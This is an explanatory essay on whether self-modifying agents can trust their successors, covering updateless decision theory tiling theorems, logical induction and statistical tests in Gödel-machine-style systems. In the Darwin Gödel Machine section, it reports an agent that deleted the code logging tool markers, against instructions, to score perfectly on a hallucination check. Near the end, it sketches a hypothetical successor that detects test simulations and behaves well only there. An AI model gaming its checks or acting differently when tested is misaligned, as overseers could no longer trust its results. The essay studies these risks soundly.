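The way some agents make decisions gives them a reason to modify themselves. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, Omega, a being who predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100 only if you would have paid after heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so you should refuse under both evidential and causal decision theory. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that expects to refuse therefore has a reason to turn itself into one that pays. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai points out that this is true even of agents that foresee their later choices and plan around them.

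Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered beforehand that it might end up in its current situation. It pays after heads, so it doesn't need to bind itself before the toss. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that in normal problems this method leads to the same policy as updating on the evidence and then choosing.

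In the formal model, a policy π assigns an action to every observation, and the agent's memories count as part of what it observes. Let π* be the policy the agent actually follows and u its utility. E(u | π*(o) = a) is the utility that the agent expects, according to its prior, on the supposition that it does a when it observes o. UDT has two versions:

- UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately. On observing o, it does the a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a).
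- UDT 1.1 chooses all its actions together. It follows the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π).

Dai introduced the second version, UDT 1.1, because choices made separately can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets what it pressed, is told that this is its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it presses red on the other try, then red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2. UDT 1.0 therefore presses red, while UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green both times.

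### A theorem that leaves nothing to trust

In this model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to take particular actions on particular observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified, as when a robot only pretends to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. We can remove the self-modifications from any policy π by replacing each one with its counterpart and writing the forced actions directly into the policy. The result is the effective policy, eff(π), which behaves exactly as π does when viewed from outside.

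Every tiling theorem also needs an assumption of fairness, because an environment could simply punish agents that leave themselves alone. It is fair to penalise an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but unfair to penalise it for being written in C++. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport begin with Policy Fairness, which states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Their theorem for UDT 1.1 follows quickly:

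1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modifications.
2. eff(π) includes none, so stripping it again changes nothing, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy to every policy without self-modifications.

The agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it might modify itself anyway. A rule that breaks ties against self-modification would prevent this.

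The theorem fails the Vingean principle because one calculation settles every action in advance. With 20 possible water levels and 3 settings for the gates, the old program would have to compare 3²⁰ policies, about 3.5 billion, before the first evening, and its later selves would then have nothing to decide. Rerunning the calculation each evening would not help, since the agent would still do no real reasoning about any other version of itself. The old program could not treat its replacement this way either, because it would have to do all of the replacement's reasoning itself.

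### Trust by assumption

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it weighs one action at a time while uncertain about the others. But it sometimes has a good reason to modify itself. In the button game, for example, it would gain by forcing green on both tries. Any theorem that it declines to modify itself therefore has to exclude such failures of coordination.

Policy Coordination is the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered individually, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The button game violates this assumption because "always green" is the best policy, but green looks worse than red on each try.

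Suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every ordinary action. By Policy Fairness, the stripped version of its policy is exactly as good as the original. By Policy Coordination, the stripped policy's action in this situation looks at least as good as m. That action is ordinary, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport are dissatisfied with this proof. The agent trusts itself only because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and the proof doesn't use any facts about how the agent makes those decisions.

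### Theorem 3, one inequality at a time

Their main theorem gives the agent's knowledge of its own decision procedure a part in the proof. Suppose the agent acts tonight and tomorrow. (The model has no built-in notion of time, so any two observations would do.) Let m be a self-modifying action that it could take tonight and that would force action b₀ tomorrow, and let m̂ be the pretence of m. Write V(a) for the expected utility of doing a tonight, and w(a, b) for that of doing a tonight and b tomorrow. The theorem has five assumptions:

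- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes what the agent does on exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking the forced action anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: take the best pair of actions for tonight and tomorrow. The agent expects at least as much from "tomorrow I do whatever belongs to the best pair", together with the best action tonight, as from the best pair itself. (The argmax is the option with the highest value.)
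- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the action which looks best for tomorrow by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, although it need not know what that is.

Let J stand for "whichever action for tomorrow belongs to the best pair" and D for "whichever action UDT 1.0 selects tomorrow". The variable a ranges over tonight's ordinary actions, which don't modify the agent, and b ranges over tomorrow's actions.

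1. V(m) = w(m̂, b₀), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that b₀ is the only thing m forces.
2. w(m̂, b₀) ≤ maxₐ w(a, b₀), because m̂ is itself one of tonight's ordinary actions.
3. maxₐ w(a, b₀) ≤ max_b maxₐ w(a, b), because b₀ is one of tomorrow's actions.
4. max_b maxₐ w(a, b) ≤ maxₐ w(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. maxₐ w(a, J) = maxₐ w(a, D), by Action Coordination, since the agent is certain that J and D are the same action.
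6. maxₐ w(a, D) = maxₐ V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do D, so supposing it adds nothing.

V(m) is therefore no greater than the value of the best ordinary action, so the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. From step 4 on, it refers to tomorrow's action only by a description, as the Vingean principle requires.

An earlier version of the theorem used a cruder coordination assumption, that when the agent learns one of its actions, this never changes what it thinks best elsewhere. That assumption constantly fails for an agent managing a reservoir, since opening the gates tonight is a reason to close them tomorrow. The later version allows tonight's action to affect which action is best tomorrow, provided that J and D still agree.

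Demski, Hsia and Rapoport admit that their limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to weaken these limits, but not to remove them altogether. A learning agent can never find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it cannot observe all the consequences in a finite time.

### An agent that is 80% sure of its later calculation

Most of the trust in this proof comes from step 4, which can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose tonight's action makes no difference, and tomorrow the better of two actions is worth 10 and the worse is worth 4. The agent knows which action is better, but is only 80% sure that tomorrow's calculation will find it. Leaving the choice open is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, and forcing the better action now is worth 10. Faith in Joint Argmax requires leaving the choice open to be worth at least as much as forcing it, so it fails here,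 and the agent prefers to modify itself.

The agent's doubt is a case of logical uncertainty, because tomorrow's calculation is a fixed program with a fixed prior. Logical omniscience would remove the doubt, but an omniscient agent that knew its own rule would also know what it was going to do, and would give every other action probability 0. Expected utility conditional on an event of probability 0 is normally undefined, so UDT 1.0 could not compare the actions. The theorem therefore requires an agent that does not know its later choices but values them as if it did.

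Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider this assumption a weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

The assumption is also one-sided, so an agent that overrates itself easily satisfies it. If the agent is certain that tomorrow's calculation will find the better action, but the calculation finds it only 60% of the time, the agent leaves the choice open and gets 7.6 on average instead of the 10 it could have had. The theorem explains why such an agent doesn't modify itself, but gives no reason to think this is the right choice.

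An agent can also satisfy the assumption without being sure that its later calculation will be right. If it has no idea tonight which action is better, forcing either one is worth 7, while leaving the choice to a calculation that is right 80% of the time is worth 8.8. As with the bet on the digit, the better option depends on whether the later calculation will be more accurate than the agent's current judgment. Greater accuracy usually requires more thinking or more knowledge, and here both calculations start from the same prior.

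The other weakness they acknowledge is that the proof relies on nested expectations. J and D describe actions in terms of the agent's own expected utilities, and the agent then calculates an expected utility from that description. It therefore has to use its prior to reason about that same prior, which can cause problems. They suggest rebuilding the proof on the probability function of Christiano and colleagues, though no feasible program could run the result.

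### A prior that has hardly begun to think

Because of both weaknesses, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport turn to logical inductors. These can reason about their own probabilities, which they set as prices in a market where simple programs bet on sentences. No efficient betting program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. But an agent that just acts on the latest prices may not be stable. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that has not yet learned a fact but foresees that it will take a payment of 10 whatever the fact turns out to be. It may want to commit to taking 5 instead, so it would prefer to switch to a different decision theory. In a Bayesian setting UDT would solve this, because the agent would use its prior to choose a response to each possible value of the fact.

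However, a logical inductor's prior is terrible, because its beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to compute. Suppose Omega asks for the $10 if a certain digit of π is odd. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of "odd" is below 10/11. An inductor that happened to start at 0.5 would pay and one that started at 0.95 would refuse, although neither probability has any basis. An agent that strictly follows UDT would stick to that initial decision even after years of better reasoning.

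*Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, a 2023 report by Martín Soto and Abram Demski, added rationality conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that this version was not very good and yielded no tiling theorem, although Soto has described tiling as one of the report's goals. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions one limited, unpublished tiling result for decisions based on logical induction, which it credits only to "Sam".

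*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy for acting on the beliefs of a longer run. This handles several known problem cases, but the post expresses doubt that it offers the insight of a real solution. The length of the first run also matters a great deal. If it is too short, the agent bases its policy on arbitrary beliefs, and if it is too long, the agent has already learned the facts it was supposed to plan for.

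One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed an agent that is not updateless about logic, so it updates on its computations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that the agent loses something in logical muggings, but suggested that it could compensate by binding itself, for instance by making another agent. It would then have a reason to build a successor that decides differently from itself, which is a failure to tile. Soto replied that the agent would have to commit before it had thought much, so it might make a bad commitment.

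Demski, Hsia and Rapoport want an agent that uses its later knowledge unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If you see ten heads in ten tosses, your probability that the next is heads should be 11/12. In one version, Omega decides whether to give you the $100 by considering what you would do after the tosses you actually saw. You should then refuse to pay, because 11/12 is slightly above the break-even probability of 10/11 and paying loses about 83 cents on average. In another version, Omega considers how likely you were to pay over all the tosses you might have seen. You should then pay even after ten heads, because being willing to pay earns you money in cases where the tosses came out differently. When its prior is good, UDT 1.1 gets both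 versions right, because it updates on the practice tosses exactly when Omega does.

The reason shows in how an expectation divides into cases. If exactly one of the observations o₁, o₂, ... will occur, the expected utility of any choice c is

E(u | c) = Σᵢ p(oᵢ | c) E(u | c and oᵢ).

If a choice made after o₁ hardly affects the other terms or the probabilities of the observations, only the o₁ term matters, and the agent decides as though it had updated on o₁. They would like a logically uncertain agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but it is not obvious what should count as an observation when the agent has only been thinking.

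### Making thought look like evidence

The proposed answer is to treat the agent's whole list of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible list. But on any given day a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating them all is far longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore has no probabilities for the observations that UDT needs to plan for.

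Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe, fills the gap with a construction called Bayesian logical induction. He calls a sentence small on a given day if the market really sets a price for it, and large otherwise. Prices for large sentences can be chosen freely without spoiling the properties of the inductor, so he chooses them to make every change of mind look like a Bayesian update. Let Qₙ be the original prices on day n, let q be one possible complete list of prices, and let q[φ] be the price it gives φ. The new probabilities Pₙ satisfy four conditions:

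1. Pₙ(φ) = Qₙ(φ) for small φ, after rounding that leaves only finitely many possible lists.
2. Pₙ(φ | Qₘ = q) = q[φ] for every later day m.
3. If the supposition names lists for several later days, the agent goes by the latest.
4. Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_q Pₙ₋₁(Qₙ = q) q[φ].

When the actual list q for day n + 1 arrives, the agent's new probability for φ is Pₙ(φ | Qₙ₊₁ = q), just as if it had observed q in the world. Condition 4 makes today's probability for φ the weighted average of the probabilities the agent might have tomorrow.

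Condition 2 is a form of van Fraassen's Reflection, applied to a whole state of belief. The construction therefore assumes trust in later beliefs rather than deriving it. Condition 2 also conflicts with the same kind of self-referential sentence that ruled out exact Trust, one equivalent to "my later price will be below 1/2". Eisenstat's starting point allows this conflict because it requires each day's prices to obey only simple logical rules, such as that the prices of φ and not-φ add up to 1. An agent that worked out what such a sentence implies could not satisfy condition 2.

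Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out that the conditions also have a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. This satisfies the condition on the average, but the agent gives probability 0 to every change of mind it actually has. Its beliefs about small sentences, meanwhile, probably imply that prices will move.

Further constraints on large sentences might rule this out. One is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. Another, which Soto proposed, is that an agent confident that every x has a property should be similarly confident that any particular c has it, even if the sentence about c is large. The agent could then apply what it knows in general about the effects of its actions to sentences like "on reaching exactly this state of belief, I open the gates". Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture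 that some version of these constraints would allow a more realistic tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

### Letting the error shrink with experience

A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. It names no author, but it is on the website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who lists a "Cyclic ablation paper" among his projects. The author is therefore probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025). The note is unreviewed, so its proofs deserve caution.

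It begins by letting Faith in Joint Argmax fail by up to a fixed amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only at step 4, and the later steps are equalities, so the bound remains ε. The agent therefore prefers a self-modification to its best ordinary action by at most ε. In the example with 10 and 8.8, ε is 1.2, the amount the agent gained by forcing the action.

To shrink the error, the note considers agents that learn from repeated decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes rational choice for agents that are not logically omniscient. These agents consider hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward. An agent keeps testing hypotheses whose promised reward is higher than it expects to get, and stops believing those whose results fall short. According to the note, if such an agent repeatedly faces the same pair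 of choices, and its estimates come to match the rewards it receives, its average loss from choosing the wrong pair tends to 0. By a similar argument, the errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also vanish on average.

An agent's average loss can be small even if it never stops making mistakes. Suppose the agent picks the action worth 4 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and the action worth 10 on all other days. By day 10,000 it has made 100 mistakes, and its average loss is 0.06. The theorem likewise allows the agent to want to modify itself on infinitely many days. This does little harm while each modification forces only one action, but a program that could replace itself completely would need only one such day to do so.

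The proof also requires that the agent's choice tonight carry no information about its choice tomorrow. In the note's example of why this matters, action X is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses well tomorrow and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while action Y is worth 0.8 and 0.1 in the same cases. X is better by 0.1 either way. But if doing X is a sure sign that the agent will choose badly tomorrow, and doing Y a sure sign that it will choose well, then X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so the condition excludes some of the cases that make updateless agents interesting. The proof further requires that a single action be best tonight whatever happens tomorrow.

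The most doubtful condition, Action-Coordination Honesty, is that the truly best action available tonight is not a self-modification. This is almost what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove. Once it is assumed, the main thing left to show is that the agent's estimates come to match the true values.

The note gives two ways to avoid assuming that choices are independent. One requires the agent's actual choice tonight to be the best one for every choice it could make tomorrow, a condition the agent can check for itself. Tiling then holds only when this condition is met, and the agent may miss the best overall policy. This approach still assumes Action-Coordination Honesty.

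The other way is to drop all these structural conditions, including Action-Coordination Honesty, and have the agent commit to exploring. It must try every combination of an ordinary action tonight and an action tomorrow infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It never has to carry out a real self-modification, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it test one by pretending to modify itself and then taking the action the modification would have forced. But the average rewards must stay constant over time, and the agent must face the same decision endlessly. At the reservoir, the program would also have to repeatedly try opening the gates fully during a flood. On each day it explores, the agent does something it expects to be worse, so it would gain that day by dropping the commitment. The theorem still holds because such days become rare.

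Even the strongest of these results concerns an agent that changes one of its own actions while keeping the same inductor. The note leaves open the case where the successor runs its own inductor, which creates a second set of prices. The reservoir example falls under this open case, because the replacement will think with a thousand times as much computation. The note suggests that the old agent might pass on which comparisons matter for the decision, instead of predictions of what the successor will do. It refers to a September 2025 manuscript by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, for a mechanism.

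Demski is still working on tiling. In *Coherent Care*, he writes that he has many ideas for his next theorem and finds it hard to narrow them down to an achievable step. He also keeps thinking of friends who are not yet convinced of updateless decision theory, which his agents follow in all the theorems above.

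## Self-modifying programs that test their successors

Some critics doubt that the Löbian obstacle would ever affect a working program. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI wrote in a 2013 post, *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, that Christiano and colleagues' probability function could have come decades earlier. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, replied in the comments that MIRI had oversold the result. He argued that people predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and said he had seen no reason why AI should be different. He also pointed to program analysis, whose tools routinely prove useful facts about software, although no tool can settle every question about every program.

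An analysis tool may report that a program meets a specification, that it doesn't, or that the analysis was inconclusive. It often analyses a simpler model that allows everything the program could do and perhaps more. At the reservoir, the tool could sort water levels into twenty bands and list, for each band, every band the level might reach within an hour under the replacement's code. If no path leads to the top band, the reservoir won't overflow. If the analysis is inconclusive, the old program can request a replacement that is easier to analyse.

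Benja Fallenstein answered that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. MIRI's work also started from a machine that accepts a change only with a proof that it is safe. Steinhardt assumed that such a machine would be safe. Fallenstein agreed, but pointed out that the machine needs to reason the same way about the machines it builds. The millionth machine in a line may follow design principles that the first cannot understand, so the first has to reason from general facts about how the later ones came to exist. The twenty bands don't help with this. If the replacement may later write new code, the model has to allow for anything that code might do, and the tool will probably report an inconclusive result.

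Fallenstein conceded that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Fallenstein expected that a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that considered billions of small changes to itself would end up broken or with different values, unless it realised that it couldn't be sure enough and rejected most of the changes. Christiano replied that he was happy to accept justified beliefs from any source, including experience, but thought that no formal framework yet captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Steinhardt still wanted a concrete example, and Fallenstein could offer only toy models.

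In 2016, the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers. One reviewer thought that the obstacle probably wouldn't affect a probabilistic reasoner that judged its own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with most of this and said that MIRI was trying to formalise that intuition. Another reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. He said the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a smarter-than-human system with human interests without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

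### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with code for its task, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. Utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and it accounts for the resources that computation uses. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

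If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues to search for rewrites, so the proof must show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources. But to evaluate waiting, the machine has to judge rewrites that it would accept later, based on proofs it hasn't found yet. If it does this by assuming that whatever it proves is true, it needs the soundness schema.

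The machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either when a rewrite has no proof of usefulness. Yet programmers constantly improve software without proving anything, by running the new version to see whether it does better.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests. The system begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a fixed language model to read, write and run code. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and those with few offspring. That agent studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored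 lower than their own parents.

Every new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks, and the more promising ones attempt more, up to 200. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier. A score near 31% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and choosing the best of many such scores favours agents that scored high by chance.

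Zhang and colleagues note that language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training. This casts doubt on the scores more than on the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although the search had not used Polyglot.

In another experiment, the system learned to pass the test without solving the problem. Language models sometimes write text that looks like a tool's output when they haven't run the tool. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agents record markers whenever a tool ran, then checked whether the model had copied those markers into its own text. One agent achieved a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check had nothing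 to detect. An agent that made honest progress came second with 1.67. This happened even though the checking code was hidden from the agents, and they cheated more often when they could see it.

A coding score is also weak evidence of which successors an agent will build. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that code better are also better at improving themselves, since both tasks involve editing code. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure based on clades, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is closer to the evidence the old program needs about its replacement, but it still relies on the descendants that someone has tested.

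### From 3,000 tests to 1,000 successors

Suppose each replacement manages the reservoir for one season, and the old program can test it on simulated seasons with randomly drawn weather. The replacement's code has no random steps, so repeating a season teaches the old program nothing. The failure rate p is the proportion of seasons in which the reservoir would overflow, with likelier weather counting for more. The replacement passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure:

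p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on a successor's failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't establish that. If 1,000 successors each fail at a rate of 0.1%, and fail independently, the chance of at least one overflow is about 63%. To keep the total risk below 5%, each successor's failure rate would have to be at most 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 clean tests per successor to support.

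Even then, a replacement that fails more often than this could pass by luck up to 5% of the time. Over 1,000 approvals, such mistakes add up unless the old program also limits its total chance of making one.

### An error allowance that shrinks

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The user chooses a total allowance δ, and the k-th attempt, whether or not it succeeds, uses up

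αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 5%, the first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly succeeding, the second 0.83%, and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is less than δ. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays below 5% however long the chain becomes. The attempts needn't be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

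One such test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets repeatedly on the new version. Each fresh example multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old one's and λ is a fixed fraction. If the new version is no better, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/α is at most α. On attempt k, the program therefore adopts the new version once the wealth reaches $1/αₖ, where αₖ is the chance of error allowed on that attempt. The threshold is $40 on the first attempt, $2,200 on the tenth and about $20 million on the thousandth.

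Because the gambler's wealth grows by multiplication, the number of tests grows much more slowly than these sums. The old program can apply the same allowances to the reservoir. To reject replacements that fail more than 0.1% of the time, it would need about 3,700 clean tests for the first and 16,800 for the thousandth. But these tests limit only mistaken approvals. Each approved replacement might still fail 0.1% of the time, so the 63% risk remains. If the old program knows that there will be 1,000 successors, it can divide the allowances for mistaken approvals and for failures equally among them, and each successor then needs about 198,000 clean tests. If the chain has no known end, the permitted failure rate also has to shrink with each successor. On the same schedule, the thousandth would need about 340 million tests.

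Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that chose among seven settings for a numerical calculation. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposed changes per run. When the program adopted any change that did better on eight quick tests, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was no improvement. Their method made no such errors, though its error rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. It used 8.9 times as many comparisons as the quick tests. A fixed 5% error allowance for every attempt also produced no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than their method.

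In simulations with noisier results, the shrinking allowance reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and it also missed some useful changes. A change with a real gain of 0.10, tested with at most 512 comparisons, had a 29% chance of acceptance at the fixed 5% level but under 5% at the level for the tenth attempt. No test with the same limits could have raised the chance at the tenth-attempt level above 15%.

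They also applied the method to a small image classifier. The program adopted a version trained further at a lower learning rate, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.36% to 77.35%. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher in development but did no better on 25,000 fresh comparisons, so the program kept the version it had. This short demonstration consisted of one acceptance and one rejection. The revised paper treats its earlier and longer training runs as exploratory because their records don't show that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

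A shrinking allowance can also stop improvement. Suppose that no possible test result is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. If a useless change passes the k-th test with probability at most αₖ, a real improvement passes with probability at most Cαₖ. Since the αₖ add up to at most δ, the program accepts at most Cδ changes on average, however many it tries. With C = 1,000 and δ = 5%, that is 50. The program can keep improving only if it gathers stronger evidence as the chain grows. Proof-based agents faced a similar limit when each successor had weaker axioms.

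Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the expected proportion of bad changes among those accepted. Each accepted change allows a larger error allowance later. Their method, TRUST, also tolerates a small loss in performance and lets a language model give more of the allowance to promising changes. They tested it on question answering and programming, with agents that rewrote their own instructions and tools. When the agents accepted any change that scored higher on a validation set, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%. The weaker guarantee suits changes that someone can reverse. A 5% limit permits about 50 bad changes in 1,000 accepted ones, and one of them could cause a flood at the reservoir.

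### Who tests the tester?

The proof-based Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher, but Wu and colleagues don't let their program change the code that tests it, the test data or the record of the allowance used. A change to any of these needs a separate argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise can't alter the rules for its archive. Later systems relax such limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. If a program could rewrite its own tests as well, passing them would no longer be evidence of improvement, so the old program would again need reasons to trust its successor's judgment.

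TRUST reuses validation tasks, so later changes may fit those tasks too closely. Gao and colleagues correct for this with a number β that the user chooses, but their guarantee assumes that β is large enough to cover the resulting bias.

### A successor that recognises a test

The statistics are also valid only if the tested cases are a fair sample of the cases that matter. Wu and colleagues drew their 25,000 comparisons from a fixed pool of images, so the result applies only to average accuracy on that pool. They add that their method doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. At the reservoir, a change could improve performance in ordinary seasons but make one flood in a thousand much worse.

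Suppose the replacement's code compares the weather with the archive that the old program uses for its simulations. If it finds a match, it keeps the reservoir from overflowing. Otherwise, it lets the reservoir fill dangerously high to earn more from hydroelectric power. This replacement would pass 3,000 simulated tests, or 3 million. 3/n would be a correct upper bound on its failure rate in simulations, but not on its failure rate at the real dam. Better simulations would be harder to distinguish from the real dam, though a replacement with a thousand times as much computation as the old program might notice differences that the old program had missed.

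Logical uncertainty was meant to help here because the old program also has the replacement's code. The old program should be able to learn from the clean runs, but trust the replacement less if it finds a line that looks for the archive. The statistical tests use only the runs, so they would give the same result with or without that line.

Program analysis does use the code, and a tool of the kind Steinhardt described might find the line. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter asked how anyone could prove what a neural network will do without running it. Steinhardt replied that nobody could prove a network would classify the next image correctly, since it might not. He thought tools could prove that its behaviour stays within well-defined limits, and perhaps that its error rate on new data is low. A proof about the error rate would have to assume that the new data come from the same distribution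 as the training data, but a successor that recognises tests could behave well in training and differently afterwards.
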